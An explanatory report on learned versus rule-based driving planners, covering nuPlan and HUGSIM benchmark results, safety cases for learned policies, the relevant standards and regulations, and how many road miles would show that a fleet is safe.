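| Replayed human drive | Recording | 93.5 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 14.8 |
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | – | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | – | 93.8 | – | – |
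| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning | 95.2 | 94.3 | 89.2 | – |
| Mosaic | Learned and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

DriveRL outscores PDM-Closed by about two points on Val14 and 14 points on Test14-hard. The second figure overstates DriveRL's advantage because of how Test14-hard was chosen, but DriveRL also outscores Look's textbook planner on that test by almost ten points.

PDM-Closed benefits from the test's scoring rules, and DriveRL has a similar advantage because it trains with the same two kinds of traffic that the test uses. Half of its training worlds use replayed traffic and half use IDM traffic. Xiaomi's team found that self-play, which they use for driving on real roads, helped little on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark's IDM traffic, which doesn't reward natural interaction with other drivers. The training scenes come from nuPlan's "trainval" recordings. If these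 include the recordings behind Val14, the policy may have trained on some of its test scenes, though this wouldn't explain its lead on Test14-hard.

Learned planners have also improved in rare situations. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) claim in *TerraZero* that theirs is the first fully learned policy to lead on both Val14 and interPlan. They criticise GIGAFLOW for training on a few synthetic maps without construction sites, crashed cars or jaywalkers. Their own simulator generates all three, which are also among the situations that interPlan tests. Good interPlan results therefore show that a policy can learn to handle a rare situation that its developers anticipated, but engineers can claim the same for rules. These results are weaker evidence about situations that nobody anticipated.

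Independent researchers can now check some of this work, because Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have released a self-play simulator, training code and trained policies. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, they claim to match the benchmark performance of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero.

### The same perception with different planners

The nuPlan comparisons leave out perception errors. Look tested planners with these errors present by keeping UniAD's perception fixed and replacing its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. The tests used HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images and adds cars that stand still, approach or steer towards the test car. None of the planners had a detailed map.

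Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner, and the standard error of the difference was 1.4. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's movements while checking them against the forecast positions of other vehicles. In 80 scenes with a stationary car, it hit that car 13 times, while UniAD's planner hit it 31 times.

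UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenes. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the test can't show whether bad perception or bad planning was the cause.

The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it. UniAD didn't forecast the turn, so checking a path against its forecasts didn't help. The same weakness limits the Mazouchi planner and the safety filters discussed earlier.

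This experiment is fairer than most because it changes only the planner, but it tests only one end-to-end model, first published in 2023. On the same scenes, a newer learned model called WA-JEPA scored 44.9. The ranking also depends on the scoring rules, since nuPlan penalizes driving in the oncoming lane and HUGSIM does not. The textbook planner that did best on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14, partly because its path search cuts corners through oncoming lanes.

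### Benchmarks for camera-based policies

Bench2Drive and AlpaSim mainly compare end-to-end systems with each other, so they are less useful for comparing learned planners with rule-based ones. Bench2Drive, the benchmark used for DRiF, has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of interactive situation. One extra failure therefore lowers the success rate for that kind of situation by 20 percentage points.

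AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab are using it for a public challenge with thousands of unpublished test scenes from ten countries. Entries must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory, and the target is a new plan every tenth of a second. These limits matter because a policy can do well on older benchmarks and still be too large or too slow for a car.

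NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes for Alpamayo 2 Super, its 34-billion-parameter model. This score can't be compared with nuPlan scores, which use a different scale, from 0 to 100.

In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* introduced a much smaller open model, a policy with 68 million parameters that uses a front camera and trains in under a day on eight processors. It was trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, compared with 80,000 hours of private data for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. KE:SAI reports that the policy outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

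The training recipe is meant to prevent the shortcuts that make imitation look better than it is. In the first stage, the network learns to perceive the road and other vehicles. It receives the car's speed only in the second stage, and points along the intended route only in the third. Training still hides each of the three route points 91% of the time, so about 75% of examples have none and the network must keep relying on its perception of the road.

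KE:SAI tested the policy on six benchmarks using the same weights. Many earlier open models used separate weights for each benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether they had learned to drive in general or only to do well on that benchmark. KE:SAI claims only that the policy is on par with the best published policies that just imitate human driving, without closed-loop training or tuning for a benchmark. This comparison excludes planners such as DriveRL. KE:SAI also helps run the AlpaSim challenge, so results from other groups would be more persuasive.

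### The missing comparison with risk-averse planners

No planner in the nuPlan tables of DriveZero, Mosaic and Look's study is labelled risk-averse. Mazouchi and colleagues tested their controller against one older method, and RUDC was tested against other learned policies, so neither comparison shows how a risk-averse controller would do against PDM-Closed.

PDM-Closed would be a convenient planner for testing risk-averse selection. It already scores 15 proposals, but against a single forecast in which every other road user keeps its current velocity. An experimenter could replace that forecast with a range of possible futures, then choose between the proposals by average score or by CVaR. Everything else would stay the same, so any difference in the results would come from the risk measure.

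DriveRL's training reward shows how much risk a planner can accept when it maximises average reward. A collision subtracts 1 and ends the run, reaching a goal adds 0.5, and each step of perfect driving adds 1/110. With the published discount factor of 0.99, continued perfect driving adds up to about 0.91. Suppose the policy can either drive on safely and miss the goal, for a total of 0.91, or take a risk that yields 1.41 if it succeeds and −1 if it ends in a collision. By this calculation, the risky option has the higher average reward unless the probability of a collision exceeds about 21%, though such choices may be rare in practice.

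The benchmark score is also a plain average, so it can rank a cautious planner below a riskier one. Suppose one planner scores 94 in all 1,118 scenes of Val14, while another scores 0 in 12 scenes because it crashes and 96 in the rest. The second planner ranks higher, with an average of 95.0. A study of risk-averse planners on nuPlan would therefore have to report collisions and the worst scenes separately.

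### What a higher score says about safety

Le Large and colleagues found that the combined planner Mosaic, with its collision check removed, scored higher than PDM-Closed on Val14 despite having more collisions. Mosaic had 40 at-fault collisions and scored 92.8 in reactive traffic, while PDM-Closed had 25 collisions and scored 92.2. Mosaic made up for its extra collisions by driving better in other scenes.

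With the check in place, Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions. The fall from 40 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Chance could more easily explain the difference between Mosaic's 16 and PDM-Closed's 25. If the two planners had the same true collision rate and their results were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. Both planners drove the same scenes, so comparing them scene by scene could give a clearer answer.

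Many of the remaining collisions are also weak evidence about the planner. Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 and concluded that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of those runs began in or just before an unavoidable collision, and the other five used recordings with false or unstable detections. Another vehicle caused two more collisions, but the scoring software counted them against the planner. The researchers attribute the last four to noisy perception data and to the assumption that other road users keep their velocity.

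The leading planners' scores now differ by less than these errors. In reactive traffic on Val14, DriveRL leads Mosaic by 0.07 points, which is less than the 0.09 points the average would move if one scene's score changed from 0 to 100.

A planner can avoid collisions better than another and still score lower overall. On navhard, a test that simulates each plan for a few seconds and includes starts from disturbed positions, DriveZero reports overall scores of 56.6 for the rule-based PDM-Closed and 55.6 for the learned DriveRL. DriveRL did better on the collision measure, at 99.1 against 94.4 in the first stage and 94.4 against 90.5 in the second, but its lower scores on progress and comfort outweighed that advantage.

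The larger problem is that Val14 contains only about 4.7 hours of driving. If a planner completed it without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as one collision per hour and a half of similar driving, at 95% confidence. That doesn't translate directly into a rate on the road, because the scenes are harder than average driving. nuPlan also gives the same zero to a low-speed scrape as to a fatal crash, and a few hours of simulation contain too few severe events to show which of two good planners would cause fewer of them.

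## What does a safety case for a learned driving policy contain?

A safety case for a learned driving policy contains a claim that the car is acceptably safe in stated conditions, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. The argument is usually the hardest part. A million simulated lane changes without a collision support the claim that a car changes lanes safely only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones and the policy in the simulator is the one in the car. Each of these conditions is another claim that needs support, so the safety case divides claims into narrower ones until a measurement, a test or a proof can settle each of them.

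### A small case for one lane change

Suppose a carmaker wants to use a learned lane-change policy on dry motorways at up to 100 km/h. The main claim in its safety case is that the car will not pull out if doing so would force the driver behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². The figures in this example are invented, and the distances and test numbers follow from them.

The requirements come first because every other part of the case depends on them. When the car pulls out in front of a van doing 130 km/h, the van gains 8.3 m on it every second. If the van's driver takes 1 second to react, the gap has to be at least 20 m when the car crosses the lane line. If the car crosses the line 2 seconds after the policy decides to pull out, the sensors have to detect the van at least 37 m back at the time of the decision. Under the same assumptions, the detection distance is 149 m for a vehicle doing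 180 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German motorway network. A maker that writes 130 km/h into the requirements can make its case much more easily, but the case doesn't cover the faster vehicle.

The maker also has to decide what failure rate it can tolerate. Suppose it accepts one dangerous pull-out in ten million lane changes, and a fast vehicle is close behind in one lane change in a hundred. The car may then get one such encounter in 100,000 wrong. If the maker allows half of those errors to come from perception, the planner may choose wrongly once in 200,000 encounters. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the maker needs about 600,000 encounters without a wrong choice.

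A safety filter that catches 99% of dangerous proposals reduces the amount of testing needed. The policy can then be allowed to make a dangerous proposal once in 2,000 encounters, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 6,000 encounters without one. Showing that the filter catches 99% takes about 300 more tests, and the filter has to stop a dangerous proposal in every test. But the argument now also depends on the filter working as well on the policy's own mistakes as on the dangerous proposals that testers made up. It won't if the filter and the policy rely on the same wrong estimate of the van's speed.

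| Part of the case | Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The limits on braking and detection distance make the lane change acceptably safe | A hazard analysis, and recordings of motorway speeds and reaction times | The hazard list leaves out motorcycles riding between lanes |
| Training data | Training includes enough fast approaches from behind | Counts by speed and distance, compared with real traffic | Simulated drivers always brake for the car |
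| Learned component | Given correct positions and speeds, the policy makes a dangerous proposal at most once in 2,000 encounters | Closed-loop tests by a separate team, including a search for failures | The test scenes resemble the training scenes |
| Integration | In the real car, the filter catches 99% of dangerous proposals in time | Track tests, deliberate sensor errors, and timing on the car's own computer | The filter and the policy share an error |
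| Monitoring in use | The maker will notice if any of these claims stops being true | Counts of overrides and near misses, with limits that trigger action | The car doesn't record hard braking behind it |

A good system has few crashes to monitor, so makers also track warning signs such as short gaps. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The researchers used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, they could pick out the crash about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time from the time to collision. That accuracy could help a maker spot a trend across a fleet, but it is too low for judging single events. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing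 that most alarms would be false.

### Three planners under the same claim

Every safety case for a self-driving car includes some form of the claim that the planner, here the learned component, chooses safe actions. The evidence a maker can offer for this claim depends heavily on the design.

| | Rule-based planner | Risk-averse online planner | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can read | The rules and their thresholds | The costs, risk factor, discount factor and transition probabilities | The reward and the training plan, but the network's weights explain little |
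| What a proof can cover | The car causes no collision of certain kinds, if perception is correct and others stay within set limits | The optimisation finds the plan with the lowest score | Usually nothing about the network itself, though a separate filter can have a proof |
| What tests have to show | Real traffic stays within the limits, and the car doesn't get stuck | Forecasts match real traffic, plans arrive in time, and low-scoring plans are safe | Failures are rare in closed loop, including in situations unlike the training |
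| A likely hidden fault | A situation that no rule covers | Settings that give later collisions almost no weight | A shortcut that earned reward in the simulator |
| What a change requires | Checking the changed rule and its conflicts with others | Checking every situation that the new setting affects | Repeating the behavioural tests after each retraining |

The proof for the online planner of Mazouchi and colleagues supports a weaker claim than the similar-looking proof for a rule-based planner's following-distance rule, because it is about a score rather than collisions. The safety case therefore needs a further claim that dangerous plans always score worse than safe ones. This claim is false at the published settings, where a collision that is certain to happen two seconds ahead adds less to the score than entering one low-risk cell. A reviewer could find that fault with a calculator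 before any testing, whereas finding an equivalent fault in a trained network could take thousands of simulated drives.

Trained networks can still have the strongest test results, as DriveRL does on nuPlan. A reviewer would have to decide how much good average test results make up for the lack of a readable explanation. The most practical approach today is to keep the network and wrap it in a filter backed by a proof, which shifts much of the safety argument from the network to the filter and the perception system.

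Risk-averse training is better evidence of what the developer intended than of whether the network chooses safe actions. Prasad's audit found learned risk estimates that were no better than chance at locating real risk, so a safety case should give such training little credit until someone has compared the network's risk estimates with measured outcomes.

### What the standards ask for

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard that deals with faults such as a memory error that corrupts a steering command. But a learned policy can pull out in front of a van even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, such as low sun that hides an approaching van from the rear camera. They also have to show that the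 remaining risk is acceptably low, including the risk from scenarios they have not thought of. Engineers can find some triggering conditions for a rule-based planner by reading its rules, but for a network they mostly have to search for them by testing.

UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, is the standard that most directly covers safety cases. It requires a safety case for an autonomous product, lists pitfalls and topics the case must address, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance, so two manufacturers can conform while accepting different crash rates.

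ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It describes a life cycle for an AI component, from safety requirements and datasets to monitoring in use, and calls for an argument that the component meets its requirements. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. ISO published both in formats that need less international consensus than a full standard. None of these five documents specifies how often a learned policy may fail, how many closed-loop tests it needs, or how much of the evidence remains valid after retraining.

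### When the policy learned from a reward

The most detailed method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages are defining the component's role, writing its safety requirements, managing its data, training it, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one.

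AMLAS assumes supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn from a reward. The main changes are to the requirements and the data.

Imrie and colleagues judge a driving policy on whole sequences of actions, because nobody can label a single steering command as safe or unsafe on its own. Edging left, for example, may be harmless if the car then moves back. By contrast, a requirement for a van detector can state what share of vans it has to find within 149 m, and labelled images show whether it does. If the policy controls the whole vehicle, its requirements are nearly the same as the vehicle's.

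A reinforcement learner also has no fixed dataset to inspect. It creates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so the developers have to show that the simulator is accurate and covers the intended conditions. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, replaces the training, test and verification datasets with three plans. The developers write the plans for training and internal testing, while a separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it hidden from them.

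The stages overlap more than in the original method. In AMLAS, developers settle the data before training. In reinforcement learning, they write the reward during the training stage, and the reward influences which situations the policy visits and therefore its data. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

The AMLAS-RL paper demonstrates its method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in zones that could damage its cargo. The verification team tested it from random starting positions and from positions 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. They also built a simplified probability model of its behaviour from 5,000 further trials and used that model to check the requirements.

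| Measure | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials near obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | No mission over 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement in the developers' tests, but not in the verifiers' hidden tests near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its plans for training and testing. This is a good result for the method, because the hidden tests stopped a policy that had passed the developers' tests.

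The test results are weaker evidence than the pass and fail verdicts suggest. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would reach the goal in at least 60.8% of 500 trials about one time in nine. If the true rate near the obstacle were 60%, a result of 57.6% or lower would occur about a quarter of the time. The evidence on the time limit has a bigger problem, because the limit applies to every mission and the tests report an average. An average of 15.5 steps in the zones could mean that half the missions spent no time there and the other half spent 31 steps, which is over the limit.

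The reward does not match the requirements either. It subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so a collision counts as much as 100 steps in a zone. The penalty per step stays constant, although the hazard analysis found that the danger to the cargo becomes substantial at around 20 steps. A policy that maximises this reward could accept an occasional long stay in a zone in return for a shorter route.

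The published formulas also contain two errors. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision adds 10 points. The formal check that should require a 60% success rate uses the label for collisions, so it requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60% of the time. The results suggest that the team's software implemented both correctly. A safety case for a real car would need evidence of that, because a policy trained on a reward with the wrong sign can be dangerous and still pass a check with the wrong label.

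### Waymo's method and Aurora's review

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not a complete case that outsiders could trace to the evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company based deployment decisions on readiness reviews and on monitoring after approval, with the aim of avoiding unreasonable risk. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the later version as layered, dynamic and credible. Waymo identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria separately for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. It updates the case as it gains experience, and uses a Case Credibility Assessment to check whether the argument is reasonable and the evidence trustworthy.

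One piece of evidence comes from staged and simulated conflicts, in which Waymo compares its system with NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) sets the criterion that the system must do at least comparably well in each group of scenarios and road users, so being excellent at avoiding lorries can't make up for hitting more cyclists. The test suits a learned policy because it judges only what the car does. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on the reference driver and on which scenarios Waymo includes.

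Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, had its safety case reviewed in 2026 by Edge Case, an outside engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. Over three months, Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole case and a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It compared them with UL 4600, ISO 26262, guidance from an industry consortium, and safety elements from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Edge Case found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

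These findings describe the quality of the argument more than the safety of the lorries. Edge Case also says the review confirmed that hard facts support Aurora's safety claims, but checking a sample can't establish that. Suppose a case has 1,000 claims and one is false. A reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing it. An experienced reviewer can do better by choosing the claims most likely to be wrong. The announcement doesn't give the number of claims or the size of the sample. It also doesn't name ISO/PAS 8800 among the yardsticks, though its list is not complete.

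Aurora retained Edge Case for the review, and both companies disclosed that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports that he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. The review is more scrutiny than most makers have invited, but a regulator that relied on such a review would have good reason to insist on a reviewer without ties to the company's management.

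### Confirmation bias

The format of a safety case may be a problem even with an independent reviewer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended that they instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

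The best-known example is the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

Learned policies make this mistake easy to repeat. A developer can simulate a million clean lane changes overnight, and the number looks impressive in a safety case even if no scene included a fast van. The developer also chooses the scenes, the simulated drivers and the definition of failure.

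Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from how people write them. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping them, under the name "risk cases", and making them shorter and more useful to the people who operate the equipment. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), want safety-case writers to list "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and answer each one. The last column of the lane-change table lists such defeaters. Another remedy is to have a separate team run hidden tests, which in the delivery-vehicle example found a failure that the developers' tests had missed.

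These remedies answer much of Leveson's criticism if the people looking for defeaters have the time and independence to find uncomfortable ones. A list written by the developers alone will probably contain the objections they can already answer. Rewarding reviewers for finding faults would help, as would requiring the maker to publish the claims it had to withdraw or weaken.

### Who requires a safety case, and who reviews it

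The new UN rules make the safety case central to approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two texts that contain the rules, which have different legal effects. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, where an authority reviews the safety case and must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can write into their own law, and who reviews the safety case depends on the country.

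The UN forum approved both texts in June 2026, but the binding one, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it should take effect in about a month. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do so.

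Both texts require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft GTR has no numerical performance limits. The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

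This flexibility gives reviewers a lot of responsibility. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that in May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they apply the careful-driver standard. One maker could use a reference driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, and another could use a list of required behaviours, so two cars could be approved against quite different criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a longer guidance document covering the structure of the safety case went to the forum's November 2026 session.

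EU Regulation 2022/1426 already requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. This documentation is close to a safety case in substance. The regulation also sets performance requirements and tests.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State authorise self-driving vehicles, and its safety standard also refers to careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail on evidence to later regulations, and the government aims to complete the system in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help remove obstacles to deployment in the UK.

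No federal law in the United States requires a safety case. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the GTR will have no legal force there unless NHTSA writes it into a rule. NHTSA sought views on the draft, including its requirement for a "valid Safety Case", in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but Sidley's lawyers think the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles, in June 2026, partly because it expected few companies to take part. The agency is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

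Congress is considering stronger rules. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the BUILD America 250 Act would require a manufacturer-led safety case for self-driving lorries, and the SELF DRIVE Act contains similar language. A House committee has approved the first bill, but neither was law in August 2026. NHTSA can already impose operating conditions on cars that need an exemption from existing vehicle standards, and change those conditions as the system develops, under the approach in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

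California runs its own permit system through its Department of Motor Vehicles. Eno's account of the state's April 2026 update covers driverless freight, data reporting and emergency response, but does not specify whether applicants must submit a safety case. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that its national regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. China will therefore probably require a safety case, though its additions could give fixed tests a larger role than the draft does.

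Regulators have only begun to discuss what should change for learned policies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 to review the UN rules for end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and model changes, so that authorities would not have to test each AI component or approve each updated model again. But retraining can change how a network behaves in situations that the previous version handled well, so an auditor would need evidence that the company's own tests catch such changes before the update reaches the cars.

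## How much driving on the road would show that a learned policy is safe?

A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the US average for 2025. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so in the cities where Waymo operates, less than a million miles without an injury crash would show a lower rate than human drivers have. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. That record comes from a whole system, in a few cities, over many versions of its software, so it is weak evidence about any other policy.

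### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes or suffers r deaths per mile on average, and that the deaths are independent of each other. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then exp(−rn). After n miles without one, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

exp(−rn) = 0.05

r = −log(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 600,000 encounters in the lane-change example came from it, because three times 200,000 is 600,000.

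The number of miles needed is 3 divided by the death rate to be beaten. NHTSA puts the US rate for 2024 at 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which gives about 250 million miles. The rate has since fallen to 1.10 in 2025 and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The half-year figure would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, but it is a poor benchmark because the rate is usually lower early in the year. In 2014, for example, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

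The table applies the rule to deaths and to more common events. The rates for human drivers in Waymo's cities are the company's own estimates.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death, US, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| Death, US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death, Waymo's cities | 21 | 14 million |
| Reported injury, US, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |
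| Crash with any injury, Waymo's cities | 377 | 0.8 million |

Kalra and Paddock used this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to question whether test drives could ever show that a driverless car was safe enough to release. From the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the test would require 275 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has nearly covered it with a fleet of thousands, but mostly by carrying passengers after release, so it is still hard to get enough evidence before release. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing test drives with other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing.

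Even a fleet whose true death rate is half the 2025 average has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need 431 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two it would need 572 million. These figures count all deaths, regardless of who caused them.

Small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its rate was lower. Estimating a death rate close to the human rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. Large improvements are easier to demonstrate. A fleet with a death rate 95% below the 2025 average would have an 86% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death.

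### Waymo's crashes on city streets

Waymo reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, driven without a human driver in the car, through June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The next table compares Waymo's crash rates with its benchmarks for human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

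| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but three crashes are too few to measure it precisely. If the benchmark is exactly right, the data are compatible with any reduction from about 85% to 99%.

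Waymo does not publish a result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 272 million miles in the first table, but the rule of three applies only if there were no deaths in those miles. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet, since it counts people killed per mile driven by everyone. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record measures the second rate, so its benchmark has to count vehicles in crashes.

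The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. Front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 against 169. These totals include both crashes in which the Waymo ran into another vehicle and crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo, so they don't show whether unexpected braking contributed.

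### How fair is the comparison?

The human benchmarks come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles, and they exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown, a fair benchmark is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. The real differences are large too. Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

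Another adjustment covers crashes that nobody reported to the police. Operators of driverless cars have to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. Of Waymo's reported collisions, 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human benchmark.

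Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day. Its cars also drive empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure. The empty trips probably explain little of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag-deployment crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

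The choice of human benchmark matters more for a safety case. Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the new UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver. A fleet could beat the average and still fall short of that standard. Waymo also compares its cars with its attentive reference driver in particular conflicts, but says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it cannot calculate their crash rate.

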